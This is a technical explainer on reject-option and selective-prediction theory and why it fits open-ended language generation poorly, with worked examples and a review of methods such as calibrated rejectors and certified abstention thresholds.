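# Why reject-option theory transfers poorly to open-ended language generation

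## The reject option in classification and what it assumes

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit for a scanned character, a diagnosis for an X-ray, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A reject option lets it withhold the label. Abstaining makes sense when a mistake does more harm than a delay, for instance when a person can review the doubtful cases, and reject-option theory defines which cases those should be. Language models also seem to need such an option, since they produce false answers as fluently as true ones. But the theory has proved hard to apply to free text, first of all because of the assumptions it makes.

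The theory grew out of machines for reading cheques. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied the recognition of numerals printed in magnetic ink, where worn printing and electrical noise can make one character look like another. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) describes a system that can either identify a character or reject it. Each outcome has a loss, which is highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derives the tradeoff between errors and rejections when all errors have the same loss. Rejected characters in that paper go to a second scan or a human inspector.

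### Chow's rule

Take an input *x* and a list of *k* labels. The posterior is the probability of each label given the input, written *P*(*y* | *x*), and these probabilities add up to 1. Let *p* be the largest of them. The 0–1 loss charges 0 for the correct label and 1 for any other. Abstaining costs a fixed amount *c*, somewhere between 0 and 1. The rule then takes two lines:

- Answering with the most probable label costs 1 − *p* on average, because that is the chance of being wrong, and any other label would cost at least as much.
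- Abstaining costs *c*, so answering is the better choice when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, which is to say when *p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

Real costs rarely come on a scale from 0 to 1, but rescaling is easy. If a misread cheque costs $10, a manual inspection $2.50 and a correct reading nothing, then *c* = 0.25 and the machine should answer whenever the top posterior is at least 0.75. Three invented inputs show the rule at work:

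| Input | Posterior | Cost of answering | Cost of abstaining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "7": 0.90, "1": 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | answer "7" |
| B | "3": 0.78, "8": 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 | answer "3" |
| C | "4": 0.60, "9": 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | abstain |

The average expected loss is 0.19 per input, compared with 0.24 for a machine that always answers. The entire reduction comes from rejecting input C, even though "4" was probably the right answer.

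Rejection generally loses correct answers in this way, and Chow gave an example in which the loss is easy to count. Two equally common classes each produce measurements spread evenly over an interval, and the two intervals overlap. Three-eighths of all inputs fall in the overlap, where the better guess is right two times in three. A system that answers everything therefore errs on one-eighth of its inputs. Rejecting every input in the overlap eliminates these errors but withholds two correct answers for each error avoided.

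The threshold also caps the error rate at *c*, because each accepted input has at most a *c* chance of being misclassified. With *k* labels, the top posterior is never below 1/*k*, so the rule never rejects if *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*. With two labels, this happens when *c* exceeds one half.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

In many applications nobody can assign *c* a value. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say what a disengagement costs relative to a driving mistake. They instead use a formulation that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) had set out in general terms in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. It replaces the cost with two measurable quantities.

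A selective classifier is a pair (*f*, *g*). The first part, *f*, is an ordinary classifier. The second, *g*, is the selection function, which equals 1 where the system answers and 0 where it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs answered, the average of *g*(*x*) over the inputs the system meets. Selective risk is the average loss on the answered inputs alone:

selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)],

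where ℓ is the loss, *y* the true label and E the average over inputs. With the 0–1 loss this is simply the error rate among the answers given.

The selection function usually accepts an input if its confidence score reaches a threshold. For a neural network, Geifman and El-Yaniv used the largest of the *k* numbers in the final layer, which are positive and sum to 1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, their network labelled about 93.5% of validation images correctly with no option to reject. With a target of 1% error, it labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong; with a target of 5%, it labelled 96%. The error rate at a given coverage depends on the score. On ImageNet, a larger and harder photograph collection, they compared this score with a second one, which measures how much the network's output varies when random parts of the network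 are switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second, because the two scores ranked the images differently.

Lowering the threshold step by step traces out the risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. Six invented predictions are enough to draw one:

| Threshold | Prediction that enters | Coverage | Selective risk |
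|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 2/6 | 0 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | right | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | right | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 0.40 | wrong | 6/6 | 1/3 |

The curve starts at zero, rises sharply when the confident mistake is included, falls as two correct answers are added, and ends at the overall error rate of one third. A good score keeps the curve low for as long as possible.

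The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. Here it is the average of the six risks, about 0.19. A perfect ranking of the same predictions, with both mistakes last, would give 0.09. Rejecting in random order gives an expected risk equal to the overall error rate at every coverage, so the expected area is 0.33. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses random rejection as its baseline.

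AURC depends on both how often the classifier is right and how well the score separates its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC, another common measure, captures only the separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the table, the correct answer has the higher score in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A much less accurate classifier whose score separated right from wrong answers equally well would also have an AUROC of 0.75.

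Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives confident mistakes too much weight. The six predictions illustrate this. The mistake at 0.80 counts toward the risk in four rows, and in the earlier rows it is one of only a few answers, so it adds nearly six times as much to the area as the mistake at 0.40. Their alternative divides the number of accepted mistakes by all inputs, answered or not, which reduces the ratio to four to one. On five of the six datasets they tried, switching measures substantially changed the ranking of scoring methods. AURC remains the usual choice, but small differences in it call for some caution.

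The cost-based and coverage-based formulations are closely tied because every required level of coverage has a corresponding rejection cost, as Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*. In the table, requiring four answers out of six sets the threshold at 0.70, as does Chow's rule with *c* = 0.30 if the scores are true posteriors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves more generally that the same kind of strategy is optimal whether the designer fixes a cost, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage. The strategy is to predict the label with the lowest expected loss and abstain when that loss is above some threshold. Only inputs exactly at the threshold may need a random choice between predicting and abstaining.

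### Four assumptions

The derivation of Chow's rule is short because it relies on the following assumptions, each used at a particular step.

1. *There is a fixed label space.* This enters with the words "most probable label". To find that label, someone must have written down the whole list beforehand, so that the system can compare every entry. Chow's machine had a separate circuit channel for each character, and the later papers likewise begin with a finite set of labels.

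2. *Correctness is well defined.* This enters when the expected cost of answering becomes 1 − *p*. The step works because every label except the true one counts as an error, and comparing two labels is enough to tell which case has occurred. Franc and colleagues allow any loss, so that some confusions can cost more than others. The system then compares *c* with the sum of *P*(*y* | *x*) · ℓ(*y*, *ŷ*) over all labels *y*, where *ŷ* is its prediction. But the loss must still be a known function of the true label and the predicted one.

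3. *Each input has a posterior, and the system can compute it.* This is the *p* in the rule. Chow assumed that the designer knows how often each character occurs and how noise distorts it, while conceding in 1957 that realistic estimates of the noise are not easy to get.

4. *Abstention lies outside the label space and has a known cost.* This is the *c*. A rejection is never right or wrong, nobody can mistake it for an answer, and its price is set before the input arrives. The price need not be the same for all inputs: Chow's 1957 costs can differ from character to character, and Mohri and colleagues note that *c* may depend on both the input and the prediction.

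The third assumption, that the posteriors are exact, is a strong one. Chow showed in 1970 that, under this assumption, an engineer can calculate the error rate without identifying any errors, by recording how many inputs the system rejects at each threshold. An input with top posterior *p* has a 1 − *p* chance of being wrong, and 1 − *p* is also the rejection cost at which the system switches between abstaining and answering. Counting rejections as the cost varies therefore amounts to adding up chances of error. This calculation is not guaranteed to be correct when the posteriors are estimated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule also no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the posteriors contain estimation errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

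Working with coverage relaxes some of these assumptions. No one has to specify *c*, and the confidence score need not be a probability, since Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that it rank the inputs sensibly. But the ideal ranking still orders inputs by their expected loss, which is an average over the posterior. Measuring selective risk still requires judging each accepted answer, and measuring coverage still requires a clear distinction between answering and abstaining.

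### How a language model produces an answer

A language model's predictions are texts, which fit all four assumptions poorly. The model builds each text from tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Each step is therefore ordinary classification, with the vocabulary as the label list. The program appends one token, runs the model again on the longer text, and continues until it reaches a special token that marks the end.

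Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

*P*(answer | question) = *P*(token 1 | question) × *P*(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

An answer's sequence probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens, including the end marker. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.60 as the first token and the end marker 0.90 after it. The one-word answer then has a sequence probability of 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. "It is Canberra" might have 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.15, and "Sydney" 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Each additional token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1, so longer answers tend to have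 lower sequence probabilities whether or not they are true.

Decoding turns these probabilities into a text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question always yields the same answer, here "Canberra". It can miss the most probable complete text, because a likely first token can lead to unlikely continuations. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Over a hundred runs, it would produce "Canberra" about 54 times, "It is Canberra" about 15 times and "Sydney" about 9 times. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates the draws on the most probable tokens, and raising it spreads them more evenly.

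Sequence probability is a common confidence score for generated answers, but it may not be calibrated, meaning it may not match how often those answers are correct. Lee and colleagues call a score perfectly calibrated if, for every value *t* between 0 and 1, a fraction *t* of the predictions with score *t* are correct. For example, four in five answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

Calibration and ranking quality can vary independently. Halving all six scores in the earlier table does not change the risk–coverage curve, but Chow's rule with *c* = 0.25 would then reject every prediction because no score would reach 0.75. If all six predictions instead had a score of 2/3, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, since four of the six are right, but they would not help in choosing which predictions to withhold.

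## What changes when the prediction is a text

*Surface Form Competition* by Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) uses the example question "What is the most populous nation in North America?" A classifier for this question would have one label per country and a posterior that sums to 1 across those labels. A language model can reply "United States", "USA" or "The United States, with over 300 million people", because its label space is the set of all token sequences. This difference affects every step in the derivation of Chow's rule.

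### The most probable text

Finding the most probable label in a list of 200 countries takes 200 comparisons. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more texts of twenty tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Practical systems therefore search only a small part of the possible texts. Greedy decoding extends a single partial text, while beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step.

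Stahlberg and Byrne nevertheless found a way to identify the most probable text without listing every text. Each added token lowers the probability, so a search can drop any unfinished text that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They tested this on an English–German translation system with 2,169 news sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty text, an end marker with nothing before it. The most probable translations scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation, while beam search with ten partial texts scored 30.3, even though it missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences.

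An empty text can be the most probable output and still almost never occur, because the probability is spread over so many other texts. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 sample translations per sentence from similar systems. On sentences resembling the training data, the distinct samples covered between 16% and 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On less familiar Nepali and Sinhala test sets, they covered less than 1%. When the empty text appeared among the thousand samples, it typically appeared only once.

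Better training would not necessarily remove the problem. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a perfect model of slightly faulty data. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples instead contain one of ten equally likely bad outputs. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad one ε/10, so the good ones are more probable as long as ε is below one third. As the number of good answers grows, it takes less noise to make a bad text the most probable. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts and there are again ten bad outputs, ε must be below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ for the good abstracts to be more probable.

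Their measurements fit this account. With LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model not trained to follow instructions, the most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Most of the other prompts were factual requests with a single answer. The population question is of this kind, so its most probable reply may well be a country. An empty reply is more likely to be the most probable one for requests such as "Describe life in North America".

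Models trained as assistants also concentrate probability on fewer texts. The most probable output was empty in 16% and 7.7% of cases for two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on instructions and conversations. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, in later Llama models. Assistant training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. Even a branching factor of 1.2, sustained over twenty tokens, leaves the equivalent of about 38 equally likely texts, and a highly probable text can still be false.

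The most probable text may also be the wrong target. Eikema and Aziz observe that it is the best choice only under the 0–1 loss, which treats every departure from the reference text as a complete failure. If the loss is smaller for near misses, the best choice is the text that most resembles the model's other likely outputs on average, and an empty text resembles none of them. They found that choosing texts this way, using 30 samples per sentence, beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala but not for German. Reject-option theory can accommodate such a loss, since its general rule is to minimize expected loss, but someone has to decide how large the loss should be for each difference between two texts.

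### Probability divided among phrasings

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.15 to each of six replies that mean the United States: "United States", "the United States", "USA", "the US", "America" and "United States of America". Their total probability is 0.90. With a rejection cost of 0.5, Chow's rule requires a top posterior of at least 0.5. The top sequence probability is 0.15, so the system withholds an answer that is very probably right. The same model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60. The system accepts this wrong answer, which has only one common wording.

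In classification, where exactly one label is right, the probability of a label is also the chance that answering with it will be correct. In the example, the model has a 0.15 chance of producing "USA", but if its 0.90 is accurate, "USA" has a 0.90 chance of being correct, and so does each of the other five wordings. Those six chances add up to 5.4, so they cannot be a posterior over texts. The model's token probabilities give the chance of producing a text, so they cannot replace the chance of being correct that Chow's rule requires.

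Holtzman and colleagues call this division of probability surface form competition. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" when they offered it those two options, but favoured "Canada" when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A." Small changes matter too. The phrase "it was 3:30 AM" was roughly fifty times less probable than "it was 3 AM" as the reason a bar closed.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a way to measure the effect in multiple-choice tests. For each option ℓ, let *G* be the set of all texts with the same meaning, including ℓ itself. The amount of competition is

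*P*(*G* | *x*) − *P*(ℓ | *x*),

summed over the options. For "United States" in the example, it is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The paper also gives a condition under which competition cannot change which option wins: the total probability of all unlisted texts must be smaller than the gap between the top two options.

A reject option is more vulnerable to probability being split among wordings than this condition suggests. If "Canada" has a probability of 0.05 and "United States" has 0.15, "United States" is still the more likely answer, but Chow's rule would reject it because 0.15 is too low. Setting a target coverage instead of a rejection cost does not help much, because a risk–coverage curve ranks answers to different questions against each other. An answer with six common wordings will tend to rank below an equally reliable answer with one.

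More recent models show the same sensitivity to phrasing. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one small model on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the models scored 72.3% and 70.0% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the printed options. When they instead used the most probable of up to six phrasings for each option, the models scored 70.4% and 70.3%. In a separate test, rewording only the correct options raised accuracy by about 8 points, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers picked the most probable rewording. Models with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters were also sensitive to phrasing.

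One possible correction is to divide an answer's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:", so that rare wordings are not at a disadvantage. Holtzman and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61.0% to 66.7% on one test of common sense but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on another. The ratio can also exceed 1, so it cannot replace the posterior in Chow's rule. Adding up the probabilities of the six wordings would recover the 0.90 if the system can tell which texts mean the same thing.

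### The effect of length

Sequence probability can fall enough with length to change the decision. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and a twenty-token answer has 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. At a threshold of 0.5, the system would accept a five-token reply naming the United States but reject a twenty-token sentence giving the same answer.

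Length normalization is the usual remedy. It averages the token log-probabilities, which amounts to replacing the sequence probability *P* of an *N*-token answer with *P*^(1/*N*). Both answers above then score 0.95.

This number is no longer a probability of anything the model does. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) notes that the model does not sample responses according to the normalized probabilities. If the six wordings from the earlier example had two tokens each, their normalized scores would be 0.39 each and would add up to 2.3. The paper recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalized ones for long answers, whose raw probabilities become very small.

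Averaging can also hide the one token that matters. Suppose the model names Canada in a twenty-token sentence, with a probability of 0.30 for "Canada" and 0.99 for each of the other tokens. The normalized score is 0.93. If the model replies with "Canada" alone, followed by an end marker at 0.99, the score is 0.54, although the probability of "Canada" is still 0.30. *Language Model Cascades* (2024), which adapts Chow's rule to text, finds this weakness in both the sum and the average of the log-probabilities. In factual answers, easily predicted articles and other grammatical words can hide uncertainty about a name. The paper also finds that averaging can overcorrect, so that the system rejects short outputs too readily.

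*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) measured two length biases in confidence scores for Llama 3.1 8B. As outputs grew longer, confidence based on sequence probability fell, while confidence based on two per-token averages rose. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so neither trend was justified for that task.

Removing all effect of length from the score would be a mistake in other tasks. Vashurin and colleagues found that longer solutions to maths problems were less often correct, presumably because harder problems need more steps. In *TokUR* (2025), normalizing the log-likelihood lowered its AUROC on three sets of maths problems, and a score that simply favoured shorter solutions was competitive with more elaborate ones. The correction in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* therefore subtracts the score's average trend with length and, for tasks like these, adds back the trend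 of quality with length. Estimating the quality trend requires answers whose quality is already known.

Neither version of the score is sure to rank answers well. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tested both on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For PaLM-2, the AUROC was 0.40 with raw sequence probability and 0.50 with the normalized version, and for GPT-3 it was 0.41 and 0.42. Random scores would give 0.50. Popular falsehoods may be unusually probable answers to such questions, so these figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions.

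### Answers that the dataset does not contain

One stored label is enough to judge any prediction a classifier makes, but comparing generated text with a stored answer is less informative. If the stored answer is "United States", an exact match confirms that a reply is correct, but a mismatch doesn't distinguish "America", which is correct, from "Canada", which is wrong.

The acceptable set is the set of all texts that correctly answer a given input. A dataset usually contains only one or a few of them. Mohri and colleagues encountered this in decontextualization, the task of editing a sentence so that it makes sense outside its passage. Switching a correct edit between the active and passive voice produces another correct edit, and annotators cannot be expected to write down every variant. A new output therefore has a definite loss in principle, but nobody can compute it from the stored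 answers.

In the six-wordings example, a test that accepted only "United States" would mark 85% of the model's sampled replies as wrong, although only 10% are. A selection function tuned on such labels withholds too many replies, as Lee and colleagues found with exact string matching.

Storing more wordings helps to some extent. When Janeiro and colleagues added alternative reference answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the exact-match score of their largest English model rose from 15.2% to 18.8%. They also put five worked examples in the prompt, so the extra references may explain only part of the gain. No list of wordings determines how to score a reply that names the right country but gives the wrong population, because the 0–1 loss has no value for a partly right answer.

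### Refusals are texts too

A language model declines by writing something like "I don't know". It builds this reply from the same vocabulary as its answers, and the reply competes with them for probability. Holtzman and colleagues note that such generic replies often receive high probability at the expense of the desired answers.

Competition among wordings can also put refusals at a disadvantage. Suppose an uncertain model gives refusals a total probability of 0.40, split among eight wordings at 0.05 each, and gives "Canada" 0.20. When replies are sampled, the model is twice as likely to decline as to say "Canada". But if no other text exceeds 0.20, "Canada" is the most probable single reply.

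In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found refusals being outranked in this way. They gave three models questions with passages that sometimes lacked the answer. When a model answered anyway, a wider beam search often included a reply recognizing that the question was unanswerable. Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised Flan-T5's F1 score for detecting such questions on Natural Questions from 5.7 to 85.6. This score penalizes both missed and unnecessary refusals. Across models and datasets, exact-match scores on answerable questions fell by about 7% on average.

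The wording of the prompt thus changed how often the models abstained, without anyone specifying a rejection cost. Measuring coverage also took some judgement, because Slobodkin and colleagues had to compile a list of replies that count as abstaining. Some outputs are hard to classify as either an answer or an abstention. For example, for 46 of the 1,000 prompts that Yoshida and colleagues tried on Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, the most probable reply was a placeholder meaning "no output".

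### Four ways to rebuild the theory

Researchers have proposed four main ways to repair these assumptions. One keeps the generator fixed and collects a right-or-wrong label for each answer, which turns the problem back into classification. Another groups answers by meaning before computing any probabilities. A third divides an answer into short claims and decides which to keep. The last treats abstaining as a reply that the model should learn to give at the right times. Each approach most directly addresses a different failure, though they overlap.

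| Assumption | How it fails for text | View that responds most directly |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fixed label space | Every token sequence is a possible output, and the most probable one may be empty or poor | Labelling a fixed generator's answers: judge only the text the model actually produced |
| Correctness is well defined | The dataset contains few of the acceptable answers, and a reply can be partly right | Working with claims: judge each statement separately. Labelling also helps, by judging new wordings directly |
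| Each input has a posterior that the system can compute | Sequence probability is divided among phrasings and falls with length | Grouping by meaning: combine the answers that mean the same thing |
| Abstention lies outside the label space and has a known cost | A refusal is a text that competes with the answers, and its probability does not reflect a cost | Learning to abstain: train or instruct the model to decline when an error would cost too much |

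## The view that labelling a fixed generator's answers saves the theory

Most of the trouble with text comes from having to compare every possible output, but a deployed system shows the user only one. Suppose the designer freezes the generator and its decoding method, so that each input *x* leads to a single text *f*(*x*), and someone marks that text right or wrong. The task is then to classify question-answer pairs using two labels, "right" and "wrong".

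Let η(*x*) be the probability that the generator's answer to *x* is right. Chow's rule applies with η(*x*) in place of the top posterior, so the system should answer when η(*x*) is at least 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of abstaining. In the earlier example with six names for the United States, η(*x*) is 0.90 whichever name the generator gives, so how the model divides its probability among them no longer matters. Nobody has to write down the acceptable set either, since judging one text is much easier than listing every text that would pass.

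Abstention also moves back outside the label space. The program prints "I don't know" in place of a rejected text, so this refusal takes no probability away from the answers, and the designer sets the penalty for it. This leaves the kind of two-class problem the theory was built for. The approach also works with commercial models whose internals are hidden, because it needs only their outputs and a score to rank them by.

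### Selective question answering

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) applied an early version of this idea to a model that could answer a question only by selecting a span of words from an accompanying passage, not by writing free text. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from another source, such as news or trivia. The model matched a stored answer for 81% of SQuAD questions but only 18% to 48% of questions from the other sources.

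They then trained a second model, the calibrator, to predict whether the first model had answered correctly. Its only inputs were seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest answer probabilities. Its training data were 1,600 SQuAD questions that the first model had not been trained on and 1,600 questions from a third source, each labelled by whether the first model answered it correctly. The system could answer 56.1% of the test questions at 80% accuracy when it used the calibrator's score, and 48.2% when it used the first model's top probability. A perfect ranking would have allowed 74.9%.

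The calibrator's improvement came from distinguishing familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. When the top probability was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but about 45% of the time on other sources. Passage length differs between sources, which helped the calibrator separate them. Without passage length as an input, coverage fell to 51.7%. When all the test questions came from one source, the calibrator had almost no advantage over the top probability.

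The labels came from exact matching, and some were wrong. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers to trivia questions that had been marked as errors, and found that 62 were valid alternatives or spans that differed slightly from the stored answer. This problem must be worse with free text, where answers can vary much more.

### Why the generator has to stay fixed

In classification, a designer can train the predictor and the selection function together to reduce the total loss from errors and abstentions. Adjusting the predictor can change its outputs, and each new output has to be judged. The stored label is enough to judge a classifier's new output, but stored answers are often not enough to judge a generator's, because they cover so few of the acceptable answers.

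Mohri and colleagues therefore train the generator first, by ordinary next-token prediction, and then leave it alone. People mark each of its outputs on a modest set of new inputs as acceptable (*a* = +1) or not (*a* = −1). The selection function, which they call a rejector, reads both the input and the output and produces a number *r*. The system answers if *r* is positive. The loss no longer involves any text other than the one the generator produced:

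ℓ(*r*, *x*, *a*) = 1[*a* = −1] · 1[*r* > 0] + *c* · 1[*r* ≤ 0],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Mohri and colleagues call this the induced rejection loss, and prove that the best rejector is *r*(*x*) = η(*x*) − (1 − *c*). Its sign gives exactly the decision that Chow's rule requires.

A rejector that reads the output has an advantage over a threshold on the generator's own probability, because such a threshold is generally not the best rule when the generator is imperfect. A rejector that reads both the input and the output can learn, for instance, to reject an edit that inserts a name missing from the passage, even if the generator assigned that edit a high probability.

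The induced loss jumps at *r* = 0, which makes it computationally intractable to minimize directly. Mohri and colleagues replace it with a smooth one,

e^(α(*r* − *a*)/2) + *c* · e^(−β*r*).

The first term grows as the rejector becomes more willing to accept, and is larger for a wrong output than for a right one. The second grows as the rejector becomes more willing to reject. The constants α and β must place the minimum of the expected loss at *r* = 0 exactly when η(*x*) = 1 − *c*, which builds the threshold into the rejector. If training brings the smooth loss to within ε of its minimum, the induced loss is within a constant times √ε of its own minimum.

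They tested this on decontextualization, the sentence-editing task. They judged 2,000 edits by a fixed model and found 11% of them wrong. They trained the rejector on 1,500 of the edits and tested it on the other 500, rotating the split four times. With *c* = 0.07, it accepted 90.6% of the edits, and 5.1% of those were wrong, about half the original rate. A rejector trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, accepted only about 64.4% at the same error rate.

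There was little room for improvement, since 89% of the edits were right and even a perfect rejector aiming for 5% errors could accept no more than 0.89/0.95, or about 94%, of them all. But the sample was small. Each test split had only about 55 wrong edits, and the rejector accepted roughly 23 of them. The researchers also left out every case in which the generator had itself declared the edit impossible or unnecessary, so the experiment does not cover a generator's own refusals.

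### Calibrating a threshold to a target error rate

The 5.1% in this experiment is a measurement, and another sample of edits would have given a somewhat different number. An operator who wants to promise an error rate in advance needs an upper bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv had already computed such bounds for image classifiers, and with right-or-wrong labels the same calculation works for text:

1. Collect a calibration set of inputs from the same source as the future ones, run the frozen generator on them and label its answers.
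2. Choose a threshold for the confidence score, and count the accepted answers (*m*) and the wrong ones among them (*w*).
3. Find the largest true error rate at which *w* or fewer errors in *m* answers would still have a probability of at least δ, for example 5%. This is the binomial tail bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound.
4. Keep the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target.

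Here is an invented example with 200 labelled answers, a target of 10% and δ = 5%:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 10 | 6.7% | 11.0% |

The system should use the threshold of 0.8, which accepts half of the answers. At 0.7 the observed error rate is also below 10%, but with ten errors in 150 answers, the true rate could still be 11%. Certifying a 10% target requires at least 29 accepted answers, even if all of them are right.

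Trying many thresholds raises the chance that one of them passes by luck. One remedy is to divide δ among all the thresholds the search will try, which makes each bound stricter. Another is to fix the thresholds beforehand and test them in order from strict to loose, stopping at the first failure, as in the table.

The bound holds for any confidence score. If the score ranks answers badly, the procedure accepts few of them or fails to certify the target, but it still certifies a false error rate with probability at most δ. This is probably the best argument for the approach, because the guarantee does not require an accurate posterior. The operator needs a good estimate of η(*x*) only to achieve high coverage.

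### Entailment as the label

Lee and colleagues applied this procedure to open-ended questions in a method called SGen. They count a generated answer as right if it entails the reference answer, meaning that the reference must be true if the generated answer is. "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton" passes against a reference that names Thomas Andrew Felton, although the two sentences do not match. Certified methods call the selective risk under a right-or-wrong label the false discovery rate, so SGen controls the false discovery rate with respect to entailment. For a target ε, the guarantee has the form

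P( P(answer does not entail the reference | the system answers) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new questions and the outer one over calibration sets. With δ = 0.02, at most one calibration set in fifty should lead to a threshold that misses the target. If no threshold can meet the target, the method returns the lowest bound it found, and the guarantee holds for that bound instead.

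Since labelling answers by hand is expensive, Lee and colleagues also use questions without hand labels. An entailment classifier, a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares each generated answer with its reference. If it considers a contradiction sufficiently unlikely, the answer gets the pseudo-label "right", and otherwise "wrong". Some pseudo-labels are mistaken, but the following identity corrects for them, with each term taken as a share of the accepted answers:

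true error rate = wrong answers pseudo-labelled right − right answers pseudo-labelled wrong + all answers pseudo-labelled wrong.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, and that the classifier passes 30 of these and fails 50 right ones. It then pseudo-labels 220 answers as wrong, and the true number of errors is 30 − 50 + 220 = 200. Nobody knows these counts for future questions, so each term needs a bound. The hand-labelled answers give an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second, and the pseudo-labelled answers give an upper bound on the third. SGen combines the resulting bound with the one from the hand labels alone, weighting each by its share of the data.

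The main experiment used questions from Natural Questions, with a target of 25% and δ = 0.02. The researchers hand-labelled 4,595 answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 by Alpaca-7B, and kept a fifth of each set for testing. They tried sequence probability as a confidence score, as well as a self-consistency score, which measures how well further sampled answers agree with the first. These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo:

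| Calibration labels | Confidence score | Questions answered | Wrong by entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, by hand | Self-consistency | 86% | 22% |
| Entailment, by hand and pseudo-labels | Either score or both, chosen by SGen | 73% | 16% |
| Exact match | Self-consistency | 53% | 9% |
| Exact match | Sequence probability | 55% | 13% |

With the same self-consistency score, entailment labels let the system answer 86% of the questions, compared with 53% for exact-match labels. The exact-match version failed to certify the 25% error target in any of the 100 random splits, even though its error rate by entailment was well below the target. It counted so many correct answers as errors that its error bound never fell to 25%.

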